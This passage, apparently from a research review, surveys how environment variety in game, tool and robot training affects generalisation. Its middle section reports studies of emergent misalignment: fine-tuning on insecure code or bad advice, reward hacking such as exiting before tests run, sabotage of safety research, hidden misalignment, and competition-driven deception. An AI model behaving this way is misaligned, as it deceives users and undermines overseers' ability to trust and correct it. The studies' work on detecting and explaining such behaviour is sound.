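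A cheaper version of this experiment would give the same game training to copies of one model saved at different stages of pretraining. If the benefit appears only after the model has learned the relevant mathematics from text, the game training is probably helping it use what it already knows. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training with random rewards as a related test for abilities that a model has but doesn't yet show. In its experiments, two starting models changed by different amounts when trained on the same answers and the same random rewards, so what a model gains from training depends partly on the starting model.

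## How many different environments are needed

A model that improves after game training may have benefited from the variety of the games or just from extra practice. Researchers can separate these effects by changing the number of games while keeping the amount of training the same, as Cobbe and colleagues did with the levels of CoinRun. In 2026 several groups varied the number of whole games or other environments, but not all kept the amount of training the same.

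### One game or three

*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by self-play on the three games used in SPIRAL: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and a negotiation game. SPIRAL rewards a model only for winning, which can reinforce rules of thumb that are useless outside the game, such as which card beats which. *Stratagem* therefore used GPT-4 to rate the reasoning in the game records. The learning signal from each game was Aφ + 0.2ψ, where A is how much better the result was than expected, φ (from 0 to 1) is the rating for abstract reasoning, and ψ (from −1 to 1) is the rating for reasoning that develops from turn to turn.

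They trained one model on all three games and three others on one game each. The three-game model was the best on five of nine tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, and tied for first on a sixth. Its average was 47.2, compared with 45.9 for the best single-game model, which had played only Kuhn Poker. But about 1.0 points of that 1.3-point lead come from getting a total of three more questions right on two short tests, which have 30 and 40 questions. The experiment is too small to show that three games are better than one.

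### Twenty-nine families of games

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range. They started with the same three games and had GPT-5 invent new ones, writing the rules first and then the code. The code had to fit one of three templates, for placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards or trading resources. The template controlled the rewards and kept hidden information hidden. A second language model programmed each game again from the rules alone, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions gave different results in any of 60 test games. They also rejected games whose results always matched those of an existing one.

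The collection includes 26 games from 80 proposals. In one of them, players place neutral or "hot" stones, and a line of neutral stones wins while a line of hot stones loses. In one of the card games, players add up their cards, divide the total by a fixed number and compare the remainders.

With the original three, this made 29 families. Li and colleagues varied the encoding, rules and size of the games within each family. A change of encoding affects only the text, such as the symbols for the pieces or the names of the squares. A change of rules might forbid taking the centre on the first move, and a change of size might enlarge the board to 5×5. The collection has 336 variants, of which 173 change the encoding, 86 the rules and 77 the size.

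Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, then played the games against itself, writing out its reasoning before each move. Smaller models learned to imitate its trajectories, the records of each player's observations, reasoning and moves during a game. Li and colleagues tested the smaller models on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic, and keeping track of positions and objects.

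In one experiment, the number of trajectories stayed fixed while the number of families varied. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1 with 4 families to 63.5 with 23. In the other, the model trained on all 29 families while the number of trajectories varied. The score rose from 57.0 to 62.3 by about 1,000 trajectories, or roughly 35 per family. More trajectories from the same games added almost nothing after that, so the improvement in the first experiment probably came from the variety of families.

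The improvement was modest, though. The model scored 45.5 before any of this training, so four families provided 13.6 of the 18.0 points it gained with 23. In the main training run, which used all 29 families, it scored 62.5, a point below the average for 23, so differences of about a point may be noise.

The largest gain came from going from four families to eight, which the templates may partly explain. Only five of the 29 families involve trading. If the researchers drew families at random, a set of four would contain no trading game about 45% of the time, compared with 17% for a set of eight. Some of the benefit of more families may therefore come from having all three kinds of game.

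### Copying moves with and without the reasoning

Li and colleagues also compared the games with other training data, using four starting models. The table gives average scores on the 13 benchmarks. Training for the last three columns used the same teacher and number of tokens. For the "moves only" column, the researchers deleted the reasoning from the 29 families' records.

| Starting model | Before | Moves only | Non-game reasoning | 3 games | 29 families |
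|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |

Training Qwen3-4B-Base to copy the teacher's moves and reasoning raised its score from 45.5 to 62.5, but training it to copy the moves alone lowered the score to 28.8. The score most likely fell because the model stopped working towards an answer and instead began 99.9% of its responses with the final answer. The three larger models also tended to put their answers to mathematics problems in square brackets, as if they were game moves.

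An archive of human chess games also contains moves without reasoning, so training a language model on one may have the same effect. The low scores are weaker evidence of how much a network could learn from moves, because they mostly reflect the loss of a useful habit, and several are at or below chance.

The successful version also doesn't test what games alone can teach, because the records, like SPIRAL's imitation data, could pass on some of the skill of a broadly trained teacher. The teacher's reasoning about a card game contained English, arithmetic and case-by-case analysis. When the same teacher reasoned about logic puzzles and mathematics instead, the student reached 60.8, so about nine-tenths of the improvement did not require games.

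Mistral did 5.8 points worse when trained on games than on the other reasoning data. Training on the three original games slightly lowered its average, and its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 32.2 to 20.1 even with all 29 families. Li and colleagues don't establish why. The non-game data had some advantages, since the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and 43% of the problems were competition mathematics, but those advantages were the same for all four models.

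Going from three games to 29 families improved every model by 1.9 to 5.2 points. Qwen3-4B-Base improved only in general knowledge and mathematics, where it gained 6.1 points, and was slightly worse at logic and tracking than with three games. Li and colleagues attribute the gain in mathematics to the new card and trading games, which require players to calculate remainders, sums and bonuses. The original three games already exercised deduction and tracking, so more games of that kind added little. On this account, a new game is useful if it requires an operation that the earlier ones did not, as the experiments with brackets and cellular automata also suggested.

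### Training on hundreds of variants at once

Adding environments can also make reinforcement learning harder. After the imitation stage, Li and colleagues trained the models further by self-play. This training reinforces a player's moves when the player does better than expected for that game and side. SPIRAL estimates the expected result with a running average for each variant. This works well with three games, but with hundreds of variants the model plays each one only a few times, so the averages are unreliable. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained this way on the large collection, its score was below the starting 62.5 for most of the run, and its reported result was 62.7.

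Li and colleagues' alternative also uses information from related games. Apart from an adjustment for the strength of the current position, the expected result is

b = (K · y + κ · m) / (K + κ)

where y is the average result of the K other games of the same kind in the current batch, m is a prediction based on earlier results across the whole collection, and κ sets how much weight the prediction gets. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Suppose the model won three of four other games, so y is 0.5, while the prediction is 0.1. With κ = 4, the expected result is 0.3. A win then produces a learning signal of 0.7 and a loss produces one of −1.3. With this method, self-play raised the score to 64.9.

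The larger collection also led to fewer draws, which matters because a model learns little from games that always end in a draw. As Qwen3-4B-Base got better at the three original games, the share of draws rose from 7% to 25%. On the larger collection with the new method, it fell from 7% to 5%.

### From dozens of environments to thousands

Most of the work with larger numbers of environments is about tool use, because businesses want language models that can operate software. An environment here is usually a simulated online service, with a database and tools for reading or changing it. A flight-booking service, for example, might have tools for finding seats, making a booking and updating a calendar.

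In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 85 such environments and trained models on random subsets of 50 and 75 and on all 85. Scores on a test of multi-turn tool use rose with each increase, for all three model sizes. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues report as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment were equally useful. The smaller sets presumably also had fewer training tasks, in which case the experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity.

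Xu and colleagues' comparison with other collections is more informative. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 24.1 on four benchmarks before this training. It averaged 30.8 after training on their 85 environments, 29.6 after training on another group's 191, and 25.5 after training on a third group's 526. An 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after training on the 526 environments than before. The number of environments clearly didn't decide the result, but it is impossible to say what did, because the three groups differed in how they wrote tasks, checked the environments and trained the models.

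Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of environment counts in *Agent-World*. They had language models search the web for real data on thousands of topics, turn the data into databases and write tools for them. This produced 1,978 environments with nearly 20,000 tools. They trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments, and tested them on four kinds of task from existing benchmarks. The average success rate rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The gains were largest between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500.

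Half of the improvement came from web-search tasks, on which success rose from 7% to 47%. The starting figure of 18.4% matches the scores of the untrained Qwen3-8B, so the rise includes whatever the model would have learned from practising with tools in any environment. Dong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the total number of tasks the same. The results are good evidence that a larger collection made a better training set, but weaker evidence that variety was the reason.

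Choosing the environments well also helped. Dong and colleagues tested a trained 14-billion-parameter model, used another model to identify the environments where it performed poorly, and generated new tasks for those environments. After two rounds, the trained model's success rate on database tasks rose from 29.5% to 38.1%. Some of this gain came from the additional training, but in XLand, too, agents succeeded only when the training procedure kept choosing suitable tasks.

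Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* that more programming problems of the same kind can add little. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on either 25,000 or 81,000 real coding problems, progress levelled off early in both cases. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the smaller set, with no extra training time, gave better results on most programming measures than using the larger set.

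The source of the artificial problems also mattered. A language model wrote some of them after reading solutions to the real problems, and others after reading random pieces of public code. With difficulty matched, the problems based on public code led to higher programming scores. Sancaktar and colleagues attribute this to greater diversity, since variations on the real problems stay close to what the training set already contains.

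### Rooms and objects for robots

Robotics has cleaner experiments on this question, because researchers can count rooms and objects and test a robot in places it has never been. Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues did this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They recorded more than 40,000 human demonstrations of simple tasks, such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place. They trained robots to imitate them, separately varying the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations, and tested the robots in over 15,000 trials.

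Performance in new rooms and with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training rooms and objects. Under a power law, each doubling multiplies the remaining gap to perfect performance by the same factor. For example, if a robot fails 40% of the time in new rooms after training in 8 rooms and 28% after training in 16, the factor is 0.7, and we would expect it to fail about 20% of the time after 32 rooms and 14% after 64. The improvement shrinks with each doubling, and the failure rate never reaches zero.

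Once there were enough demonstrations for each room or object, adding more had hardly any effect. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many rooms as possible, using a different object in each room and recording about 50 demonstrations there. Four people following this plan collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to perform two tasks with about 90% success in new rooms with new objects.

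The same pattern appeared with whole homes in 2025, when the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. The more homes its training data covered, the better it performed in unfamiliar ones. With about 100 homes, it performed almost as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes. But π0.5 had also learned from images and text on the web and from other kinds of robots, and it did considerably worse without the other robots' data. The figure of 100 homes therefore applies only to a model also trained on such data.

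More variety isn't always better. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that adding tasks helped more than adding demonstrations of each task, but that differences between human demonstrators could hinder learning. If one person moves quickly and another slowly, the robot has to learn both styles, although the difference is irrelevant to the task.

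Lin and colleagues trained robots that could pour water in a room they had never seen, but that training did not prepare them to fold a shirt. A new room is closer to a new level of a game than to a new game. Several dozen rooms were enough for good within-domain generalisation on one simple task.

### What counts as a different environment

Counting environments requires a way to tell them apart. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its rules, which determine the possible states, the available actions, the effects of those actions, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. It defines a task as a goal within an environment, together with a starting position, any constraints and a test of success.

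A bigger archive of chess games adds trajectories, a book of checkmate-in-three puzzles adds tasks, and a version of chess that lets players put captured pieces back on the board adds an environment. The levels of CoinRun are tasks by this standard, and so are most of the games in the original XLand, because those games shared the same physics and controls. The hidden rules that AdA had to discover come closer to being new environments.

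Zhang and colleagues argue that only new environments teach an agent to adapt to new rules. They accept that more tasks may be enough for a product that always works in the same setting. Their position paper contains no experiment comparing new environments with more tasks.

They also propose a way to measure the difference between two environments, E and E′:

d(E, E′) = the largest value, over agents π, of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

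P(z | π, E) is the probability that an agent π experiences the sequence z of observations, actions and feedback in environment E, and D is a measure of how far apart two such distributions are. If d is zero, no agent in the comparison could tell the two environments apart, even if the environments have completely different code.

The measure is less useful for judging how different two environments are. A common choice for D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, which is at most 1. Replacing the letters on a text chessboard with other symbols makes d equal to 1, because the first observation already differs, and d is also 1 between chess and a simulated stock market.

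Li and colleagues measured the effect of a new rule more directly. They played the same random moves in a game and in its variant, with the same random events, and counted how often the results differed. The share ranged from 2% to 100%, with a median of 63%. For a change of encoding, it is always zero because the game stays the same. Yet the models' results still depended on the encoding even after self-play training, so a variant with the same rules can still be a new problem for a model. Nagar and Tan's Tic-Tac-Toe models were also sensitive to how the board was presented.

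Li and colleagues measured the variety of a whole collection with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different items. Ten identical games score 1, and ten games with nothing in common score 10. Two games with a similarity of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, count as about 1.75 games. When the games were compared by their mechanics, Li and colleagues' 29 families scored 9.1 and the original three scored 2.5. When they were compared by features such as game length and the number of available moves, the scores were 5.1 and 2.2. The same collection can therefore be counted as 336 environments, 29 families, or about nine or five effectively different items, depending on the method.

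These measures also leave out what the games require a player to do. Sancaktar and colleagues' training environments show how much this can vary even when the material is the same. Given a short program, a model might have to predict its output, find an input that produces a given output, or find an input that makes the program fail a test. In a fourth environment, the model sees examples of inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Comparing only the programs would reveal no difference between the first two tasks, although one requires following instructions forwards and the other requires working backwards from a result.

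### Why no study gives a sufficient number

Each of these experiments measures improvement on a chosen set of tests, and the number of environments needed depends on that choice. Zhang and colleagues describe the aim of training as the best average performance over a distribution of environments, but someone has to decide what that distribution includes. A few dozen rooms may be enough to learn to pour water in ordinary rooms, and several thousand levels are enough for CoinRun. Legg and Hutter's definition of general intelligence includes every environment that a computer program can describe, so any finite training set leaves out infinitely many.

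People who care only about human tasks could use a smaller distribution, as Chollet suggests, but nobody has a list of those tasks or a way to tell which environments would prepare a model for them. None of the 13 benchmarks in *GameSmith* includes conversation with a person or a physical task. After training on nearly 2,000 tool environments, Dong and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's puzzles, which was higher than the original model's score but still very low.

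A curve may flatten because the source of new environments has stopped providing anything new, so the flattening does not show that the model has had enough variety. All of Li and colleagues' games came from three templates. A hundredth game about placing stones on a grid might add very little, while a first game about giving directions would add a lot. The linear regression experiments found a threshold for solving new tasks, but all those tasks had the same form. None of the experiments with games or tools has found such a threshold for tasks in general.

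Extrapolating the curves doesn't give a meaningful forecast of how many families are needed. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 4.4 points between 4 and 23 families, or about 1.7 per doubling. At that rate, a perfect score on the 13 benchmarks would require about 46 million families. But the first doubling gave the biggest gain, and there are other ways to raise the score. After training on the same games, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 7.8 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one, a bigger difference than the one between 4 and 23 families.

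All the language models in these experiments had already been pretrained on a vast amount of human text, so the results only show how many environments were useful in addition to that text. To find out how many would replace it, researchers would have to train models from scratch on increasing numbers of environments and measure how quickly they learn entirely different kinds of task. XLand is the closest attempt so far, but its agents were trained and tested only in a world of cubes and spheres.

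## When narrow training changes a model's broader conduct

The game experiments so far measured competence, such as whether a model trained on Snake or poker solves more problems elsewhere. Training can also change a model's conduct, for example whether it answers honestly or gives harmful advice. A few thousand examples of one narrow task have sometimes changed a pretrained model's conduct on subjects the examples never mention. The narrow-data argument gives no reason to expect this.

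### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Fine-tuning is a short stage of further training on a specialised dataset, in this case by imitation. In each example the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

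How often narrow training leads to misaligned answers depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in two of the models tested, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

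Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment. Since the second control used the same code, the code alone can't explain the effect. The difference was whether the assistant appeared to be deceiving the user.

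The second control can still produce some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and found almost none on the usual questions. But when they added wording about preparing class materials, as in the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

### Cheating on tests

Models can also learn bad conduct by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests might write one that exits before the tests run.

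In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to reward hack in the company's own coding environments. The models also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, according to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). When the training prompt stated that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still cheated on the tests, but their misconduct didn't spread beyond that.

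Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct program would fail. The prompt included hints about ways to cheat, and by the end of training the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. In one follow-up test, the model was a trading assistant at a financial firm. The firm would expand its AI trading if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model could fabricate a violation. Across this and other tests, the models that had learned to cheat were clearly more misaligned than those that had not. Models trained with a prompt that permitted cheating scored about the same as models that had never cheated. However, Jose and Stastny note that another replication, with different models, found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

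They also tried to give the model the same permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how far the behaviour will spread.

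Imitation can have a similar effect. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers, and the content was harmless. The models then cheated on unfamiliar tasks, and some also became misaligned in other ways.

Training a model to cheat doesn't always change its conduct this broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but gave no misaligned answers on their main test. In a 2026 experiment, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b learned many different ways to cheat across a varied set of coding environments. They used some of these methods in new environments but showed almost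 no broader misalignment, although both became misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples. The experimenters' best guess was that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition.

### Why a narrow lesson can spread

The leading explanation is that a language model learns about many kinds of character in pretraining, because human text contains the words of honest experts, swindlers and fictional villains. Fine-tuning on bad conduct then makes the model more like the characters who would behave that way, so it picks up their other habits too.

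A simplified calculation shows why the legitimate requests make a difference. Suppose a model initially treats a careful assistant as 1,000 times more likely than a malicious one to be the author of its answers, and that a careful assistant would supply insecure code without a warning 5% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds of a malicious author by ten. The two are equally likely after three examples, and the malicious one is 1,000 times more likely after six. But if the user asks for insecure code for a class, either assistant would supply it, so the examples hardly change the odds. Fine-tuning does not calculate these odds explicitly, but strengthening a character that the network can already represent may be an easy way to reduce the loss.

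Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed some of its pretraining data, and obtained 2.1 million features. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and checked which features became more active.

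The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Artificially increasing it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models made them less misaligned. Several of the other influential features involved sarcasm or deliberately bad advice.

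Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so most of what the model needed to become broadly misaligned was probably already in the network. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

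*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model identical answers to read, introducing the speaker once as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he removed this part of the activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size made no difference. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

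This is good evidence that the relevant structure existed before fine-tuning. But removing that structure also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't separate learning the advice from generalising beyond it. Nadaf also started with a post-trained model, so it's unclear whether pretraining created the structure. His results differ from the original study's in that fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the version with legitimate requests.

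Variety in the bad data made the effect stronger. Nadaf kept the total amount of bad advice fixed and found that spreading it over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than the sum of the separate subjects' effects. This fits the leading explanation, because an author who gives bad advice about medicine, money and sport is more likely to be a generally bad adviser than one who is wrong only about medicine.

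### Rival explanations and weaker replications

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the erosion of safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. But erosion can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues used the same bad advice to train a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

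Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from similar cases. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts. They also measured how far the original model's internal activity on each prompt was from its activity on the training data. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

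Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models they only instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed no consistent relation between distance and bad answers, which suggests that fine-tuning does not switch a model to one evil character for all purposes. But their explanation also relies on earlier learning. Medical and financial advice are close together only because the original model already represents them that way.

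The effect is also less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models they fine-tuned on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both training runs. These had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, and across all the models the effect tended to increase with size. This may be because larger models represent character in more detail, though they also differ from small ones in many other ways. Large size is not required, since Nadaf's model had only 14 billion parameters. In the affected models, misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training early.

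Newer models may be more resistant. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found large differences between them, with the smallest effects in the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. Among the other six, newer models did not consistently show smaller effects.

Small details of the data can also change the results. Wang and colleagues largely reversed GPT-4o's misalignment with 35 training steps on secure code or good health advice. The models in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also seemed to recover almost at once, mostly because the responses differed in length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

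Some apparent fixes only hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told to answer as Python code. A model that has learned to deceive in a game might similarly pass an ordinary honesty test but fail one that resembles the game.

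### Games that reward deception

Few studies, if any, have trained a model on a deceptive game, such as poker or Diplomacy, and then tested its honesty outside games.

The closest experiments test models' skill at reading and influencing people. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Avalon and Werewolf, in which some players conceal which side they are on. Rewarding the models only for winning did not reliably make them better players. Rewarding them for identifying the other players' sides worked better, and raised one model's accuracy in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. A model could improve at these skills without becoming less honest outside the game, so the tests do not show whether the training changed the models' broader conduct.

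Competition can make models more deceptive in the task they are competing in. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. Deception increased even when the models were instructed to remain truthful. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents that adapted their strategies only to win also became more deceptive, and that their deceptive strategies carried over to other competitive settings. Neither result shows whether such a model would mislead someone who asked it for medical advice.

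*Four Bridges* (2026) provides some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from honesty learned elsewhere to play in a game. Researchers invented a game and had leading models play it without training on it. The models behaved deceptively 73% of the time on average, although nobody had told them to. Two methods for making models more honest, both developed for other situations, reduced the deception.

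If the leading explanation of emergent misalignment is right, the effect of training on a deceptive game should depend on whether the deception reveals anything about the player's character. Honest people bluff at poker too, so a record of bluffs is no more evidence of a dishonest author than insecure code written for a class. Lying to customers is evidence of dishonesty, because an honest seller would not do it. Training on poker should therefore do less damage than training on dishonest sales, particularly if the records make the rules clear. No one seems to have tested this, and GPT-4.1's 7.1% rate of misaligned answers suggests that a legitimate setting may not protect a model completely.

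A poker network trained from random parameters can learn to bluff, but it hasn't learned anything about honest and dishonest people, so bluffing can't make it more like either. The same training might change how a language model answers questions about tax or medicine, because the model has already learned how bluffing relates to other kinds of conduct. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't refute the narrow-data argument, which is about systems that learn from scratch. How much narrow training changes a model's broader conduct appears to depend on how much the model had already learned, though testing this directly would require applying the same fine-tuning to models with narrower and broader pretraining.

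## How broadly trained models fare in unfamiliar games

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on games and then tested it on something else. But if varied training produces general competence, a model trained on a vast range of text and pictures should also be able to learn an unfamiliar game or control an unfamiliar body.

### The New York University argument

In 2026 Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued that AI still can't learn an unfamiliar video game as people do. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, they found a different fault in each main method. Reinforcement learners need millions or billions of simulated plays, and afterwards they can still fail if colours or positions change slightly. Planning programs, which search ahead as chess programs do, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game,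 which most modern video games don't provide. Language models have done well at some famous games, but often with software that engineers wrote for each game to interpret its state, manage memory and carry out actions. Without that software, their performance drops sharply.

On this account, the likely reason is that language models train on text rather than on sequences of game states and actions. Books and websites contain a lot of writing about games but few records of which buttons a player pressed and what happened next, so even a broad collection of text can be narrow training data for playing games.

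The paper's standard for a general player is to learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. The proposed test, quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, is to play any of the top 100 games on Steam (an online shop for PC games) or Apple's App Store after only as much practice as a person would need. A reinforcement learner mentioned in the article needed four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game. People usually work out even entirely new mechanics in under ten hours.

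People already know about doors, gravity and other games when they start a new game, but the model is supposed to learn the game from scratch. Togelius and colleagues themselves say that good games are designed around human intuition and common sense. A fair comparison with people should therefore let the model use its pretraining, as long as that didn't include the game in the test.

Togelius and colleagues predicted "almost certain failure" for a language model in a game it had not seen. Togelius's group had already adapted the GVGAI competition for language models. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the adapted competition uses a special language for arcade games, which lets researchers write new games and levels faster than models can overfit to them. In an interview for NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of language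 models in such tests, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

### Two minutes with a new game

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, built a test much like the one Togelius proposed. They chose 100 popular games from the App Store and Steam and had a language model write a simplified version of each, which the researchers then played and corrected. They recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes, so each game had about eleven players. Seven models played every game three times. Because the models respond slowly, the game paused after every second of play while the model chose its next key presses. The model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes.

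The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. This figure is a geometric mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight, and the researchers counted any score below 1% as 1%. A model that matched the median human score in half of the games and made no progress in the other half would score √(100 × 1) = 10%. The models tested made no real progress in 30 to 40% of the games, and in most of the others they reached 10 to 30% of the human level. They did worst in games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. Slow reactions don't explain much of the gap between the models and people, because the models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games.

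These results support Togelius and colleagues, but only for models up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had fallen well behind the leading models by the end of 2026. Also, two minutes of play shows how well someone starts a game, but little about what they could learn in tens of hours.

### Rules with disguised names

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game in a formal logical language and has to play with no other preparation. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested whether four language models could follow the rules of 35 such games, not whether they could win. Given a position and the players' moves, the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced exactly the right next position 95.6% of the time. It listed the legal moves without error in 83.9% of positions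 overall, but in only 15% of chess positions. When it had to follow five moves in a row, its final position was completely right 73.4% of the time, compared with about 80% if errors had been independent and occurred at the single-move rate.

A model might pass such a test by recognising the game, for example by relying on what it has read about chess when the rules mention a rook. The researchers therefore replaced the names and repeated the five-move test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings of characters, to 58.3% with numbered labels such as "term1", and to 52.3% with unrelated words such as "chair" and "forest". The researchers call the effect mild, and the model could clearly follow rules without familiar names. But the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, fell from 38.9% to between 1.4% and 8.3%, so that model depended heavily on familiar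 names.

The study did not systematically test models on games with altered rules, but an omission in the rules of *farmers*, a trading game, accidentally provided one test. Players would expect that buying or growing one commodity means losing any other kind already held, but the written rules leave this out. The models applied the missing rule anyway, although Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when the researchers asked it directly whether the rules contained mistakes. Broad pretraining gives a model expectations about how games work, and these can mislead it when a game works differently.

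### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a harder test that succeeds his coloured-grid puzzles. Players see a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours and have at most seven actions: five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. They are not told what the actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a lesson. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and rely instead on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers checked that random play could not complete any level after the first, even in a million steps.

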